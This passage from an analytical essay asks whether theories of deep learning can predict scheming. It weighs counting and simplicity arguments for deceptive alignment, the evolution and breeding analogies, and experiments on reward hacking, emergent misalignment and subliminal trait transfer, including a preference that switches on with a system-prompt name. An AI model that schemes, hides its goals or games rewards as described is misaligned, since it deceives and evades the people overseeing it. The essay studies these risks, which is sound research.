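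Both sides expect a model to understand early on what its developers want. They disagree about whether it is easy to make the model act on that understanding, and whether it will start doing so before it acquires long-term goals. In a deep linear network, a theorist can use the strengths of different patterns to calculate the order in which the network learns them. To calculate the order here, a theorist would have to express "acts on its developers' wishes" and "has a long-term goal" as patterns with measurable strengths, and no existing theory shows how.

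The simplicity argument has a similar gap. A deceptive model may have a simple goal, but it still has to represent what its developers want in order to behave as they intend. An aligned model has to represent this too, so the deceptive model may be only slightly simpler overall.

### Counting possible goals

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a shorter argument for the same worry. If there are many more Xs than Ys, then without a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith considers an argument of this form. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, whereas a schemer can have any of a huge range of goals, so there are "more" schemers. Carlsmith prefers a vaguer version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight.

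Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. In one experiment, a network learned to add numbers of up to four digits from only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of functions that fit those examples has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions get most other sums wrong. The network nevertheless did well on new sums.

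Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do no better than chance on new examples, so an inability to represent them can't explain why ordinary training finds functions that generalise. Belrose and Pope describe experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fail in this way. Many of these networks were close in weight space to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

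They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The probabilities then depend on how one divides the possibilities. If the only two are "it happens" and "it doesn't", any event gets a probability of 50 per cent.

Hubinger agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but said he had meant to count the programs or weights that implement them. A simple function has many implementations, because the parts of the program that the function doesn't need can contain anything. Singular learning theory makes a similar idea precise by measuring the volume of weights around a solution. Under this way of counting, networks should generalise, so the comparison with addition no longer refutes the argument.

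But it is then unclear whether training is more likely to produce a schemer than an honest model. Suppose training picks at random among 100-bit programs that fit the data. If an honest goal takes 12 bits to specify, the other 88 are free, and 2⁸⁸ programs have that goal. Suppose there are also about a million (2²⁰) possible schemers' goals, each taking 30 bits. Together they account for 2²⁰ × 2⁷⁰ = 2⁹⁰ programs, so a schemer is four times as likely. But if the honest goal takes only 9 bits, an honest model is twice as likely as a schemer. A difference of three bits reverses the conclusion, and nobody knows how to measure the length of a goal in a real network.

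The CoinRun experiment shows why counting can mislead. A commenter on the essay notes that moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to make the model go for the coin, even though countless stranger rules would also have fitted those levels. Another commenter replies that moving the coin wouldn't work on a model capable of scheming, since it could get the coin in every training level whatever its real goal was. That seems right, but it assumes that the model already has a long-term goal and understands its situation, which the two sides dispute.

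Belrose and Pope also estimate the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't justify such a low estimate, so they need premises about what training favours. One is that training tends to produce functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue. There is evidence for this bias, but nobody has shown that it is strong enough to rule out scheming.

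Belrose and Pope also question whether a model's goals can be counted. A hospital system might generate many plans for an operation and pick the one that another program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which the staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate. This system has an internal objective, but it wouldn't blackmail anyone to avoid lawsuits. They conclude that goals are a way of describing patterns of behaviour. If so, predicting a model's goals is no easier than predicting what it will do in unfamiliar situations.

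### Evolution and selective breeding

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue by analogy that training a model to do something does not make doing it the model's goal.

The analogy with evolution shows that an optimiser can produce a mind with different aims from the ones it was selected for, but not how often this happens. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. This is a fair criticism of the analogy as a prediction, because it doesn't specify which features of evolution caused the mismatch, so we can't check whether training shares them.

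Selective breeding is arguably a better comparison than human evolution. Developers choose a model's data and what to reward, much as breeders choose which dogs may reproduce, whereas nobody chose the environment in which humans evolved. Dogs have become much friendlier to people than wolves. Gradient descent also adjusts every weight in response to each batch of examples, whereas evolution relies on random mutations. And a language model can represent a concept such as human welfare, while no genome contains the concept of genetic fitness.

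These differences are real, but they don't show what goals a model will have. A model can understand human welfare without having it as a goal. A superintelligent dog might not be safe either, since it might prefer better owners. The evolution analogy assumes that training favours whatever inner drives work in the training environment, and the breeding analogy assumes that developers can choose environments in which the right drives work best. No theory of gradient descent implies either assumption. The breeding analogy also gives little idea of what a model will do in situations its developers never selected for, which are the ones at issue.

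### Emergent misalignment

Such reasoning has predicted kinds of failure better than particular failures. Researchers warned of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, years before language models began to do it. They reasoned that if a score is an imperfect measure of what people want, a system that gets better at raising the score may raise it without doing what they want. This argument didn't depend on any details of gradient descent. But a developer can't use it to predict which loophole a model will find, or when.

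Emergent misalignment was much harder to foresee. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user about them. The resulting model also gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found more misalignment on all six of its tests. The increase was 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and 13.4 on a general alignment test. The paper also fine-tuned models from four other families, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. Those that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more, with a correlation of −0.60. This might help explain the cause, but models with higher initial scores also have more room to decline.

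Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each fine-tuned on bad advice in a single area. On 168 questions outside those areas, with eight answers to each, the medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time, the financial model 34.5 per cent and the sports model 27.3 per cent.

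Fine-tuning on harmless data can also produce answers that count as misaligned. *Position* (2026) had another language model score answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. After fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88 per cent) were misaligned by this definition. After fine-tuning on a taste for toilet humour and the like, 47 of 1,039 were (4.52 per cent). Another team had reported 4.01 per cent for a model fine-tuned on deliberately misaligned code. Either emergent misalignment doesn't require malicious data, or the definition also includes answers that are merely odd. The rates also come from different models and questions, so one can't treat any of them as the rate of emergent misalignment.

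Training on insecure code leaves at least two solutions open. The model can write bad code when someone asks for code, or it can become a generally harmful assistant. Knowing the result, we might say that the second is simpler because it needs no special condition. But if the model had stayed well behaved outside coding, we could just as easily have said that training favours the smaller change. Since we can use inductive bias to explain either result in this way, we could not have used it to predict the effect.

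The missing information is how closely the model's earlier training on text connected its representation of insecure code to its representation of malice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found signs of such connections in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* The internal activity that a test question produced before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the model's answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also changed the activity on training and test questions in similar directions. They tried several learning schedules to steer the model towards a better solution, but none clearly kept it better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

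This comes closer to a forecast than the verbal arguments do, because the activity can be measured before fine-tuning starts. But researchers have to examine fine-tuned models to learn which activity precedes bad answers, so the prediction is fitted to observations. It also requires a model that already exists.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat.

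Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that partly explains this. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its output on some input x then changes by approximately ∇f(x) · Δ. If the student takes one gradient step to imitate that output, its weights move by

η(∇f(x) · Δ)∇f(x)

The dot product of the student's step with Δ shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction. It equals η(∇f(x) · Δ)², which can't be negative, and the same is true of the sum over any set of inputs. So if the teacher had taken a small gradient step to reduce some loss, the student's step reduces that loss too, unless the dot product is zero.

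For example, suppose training moves the teacher's two weights by 0.1 and 0, and the slopes of the output on an unrelated input are 0.6 and 0.8. The teacher's output on that input rises by 0.06. With a learning rate of 1, the student's weights move by 0.036 and 0.048. The student's first weight has moved 36 per cent of the way to the teacher's, without any of the teacher's training data.

This result about the transfer of a disposition follows from first principles in only a few lines of calculus. Someone could have proved it decades ago, but as far as anyone has reported, people looked for it only after an experiment prompted them to.

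*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) examines a teacher network that learns to recognise handwritten digits but also has extra outputs that its training ignores. A student network learns only to copy those extra outputs, on images of random noise. If the student begins with the teacher's starting weights, it still gains some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits. Cloud and colleagues reported that traits did not transfer between models that began with different weights.

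The theorem is much less informative about a long training run. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local statement about the student's first step, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that later steps may not stay aligned with the teacher. The theorem also gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so we can't use it to predict which traits a student will noticeably acquire.

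Experiments with language models have produced results that the theorem gives no reason to expect. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and adds a restricted correction to them. The correction's rank controls how flexible it is. In the language model Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins didn't transfer at all. When they let all the weights change, the transfer disappeared.

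Researchers disagree about the conditions subliminal learning requires. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect in three models when all the weights could change, or when training used plain stochastic gradient descent instead of an adaptive optimizer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must start from the same weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer without a shared start, LoRA or an adaptive optimizer, and even between models of different sizes and architectures. Its experiments used models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants, which may account for some of the disagreement. The theorem is compatible with all of this, because it proves only that a shared start is enough for a first step in the teacher's direction, not that it is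 necessary.

One of Nief and colleagues' results also bears on the argument that networks avoid sharp changes in behaviour. They fine-tuned a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a fondness for wolves, using an opening instruction that called the student ChatGPT. With the same instruction in place, 97.9 per cent of the student's answers to questions such as which animal it liked best mentioned wolves. When the instruction called it Qwen instead, only 0.9 per cent did. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore produce a sharp change in behaviour in response to a few words unrelated to the trait. The trait here was a fondness for wolves rather than a secret plan, but the result shows that a general preference for smooth functions doesn't rule out such switches.

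### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues can reasonably reply that these failures don't discredit their programme. They want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning, and the study of networks' internal mechanisms to be its biology. Behavioural testing would then be its psychology, and learning mechanics would no more have to predict a model's goals than physics has to predict a person's choices.

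They also expect work at one level to help work at another. Theory might explain how internal mechanisms form during training, or precisely define terms that interpretability researchers use loosely, such as "feature". Interpretability researchers in turn discover phenomena for theorists to explain, as happened with clock addition.

This defends the theory, but it also means accepting that the theory can't yet predict a model's goals. The analogy also doesn't guarantee that the higher levels will ever have precise theories. One participant in the online discussion of the paper asked whether there will be a theory of biology, or a formal theory of psychology. Biologists and psychologists know a great deal, but they learned most of it by observing organisms and people and derived very little of it from physics.

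The forum reviews from 2026 differ on how much this matters. A sympathetic reviewer accepts that we will always need several levels of description. A more sceptical one replies that a theory that has no prospect of revealing the algorithm inside a particular network can't be used to audit it, and so doesn't qualify as a theory of deep learning. The dispute is partly about a title, but the point about auditing is important because the theory doesn't yet cover the behaviour that safety researchers worry about.

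Another commenter thinks that theorists have been studying the wrong thing and need a theory of data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody can derive this from the three tasks' loss functions alone. Emergent misalignment poses the same problem, since predicting it would require knowing that insecure code is close to malice for the model. The sceptical reviewer objects that data can't be the full explanation, because a rock learns nothing however much data one gives it. Both points seem right, so a theory that predicts how a model will generalise from its training would need to describe the similarities in the data and which of them gradient descent picks up.

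### What reasoning can do without numbers

Verbal reasoning can identify a possible failure before anyone has seen it. Hubinger's argument shows that good behaviour in training is compatible with deceptive alignment, which is reason enough to look for it, though the argument doesn't establish that deceptive alignment is likely. An argument that an outcome is possible needs no premise about which solutions training favours.

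Reasoning also suggests which experiments to run. If a proxy and the intended goal always coincide in training, researchers can test the model in a setting where they differ, as they did by moving the coin. The theorem about subliminal learning suggested comparing students that shared their teacher's starting weights with students that didn't. The two arguments about deceptive alignment differ on whether models acquire long-term goals before they reliably act on their developers' wishes, so researchers could check for both at many points during training.

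Reasoning can also expose bad arguments, including reassuring ones. Without knowing a network's inductive biases, Belrose and Pope showed that counting functions gives absurd results. A linear network with two weights is enough to show that gradient descent can develop two properties together even if neither is useful alone. Neither result gives the probability that a particular model will scheme. The published estimates of less than 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent are judgements that nobody has derived from the learning rule.
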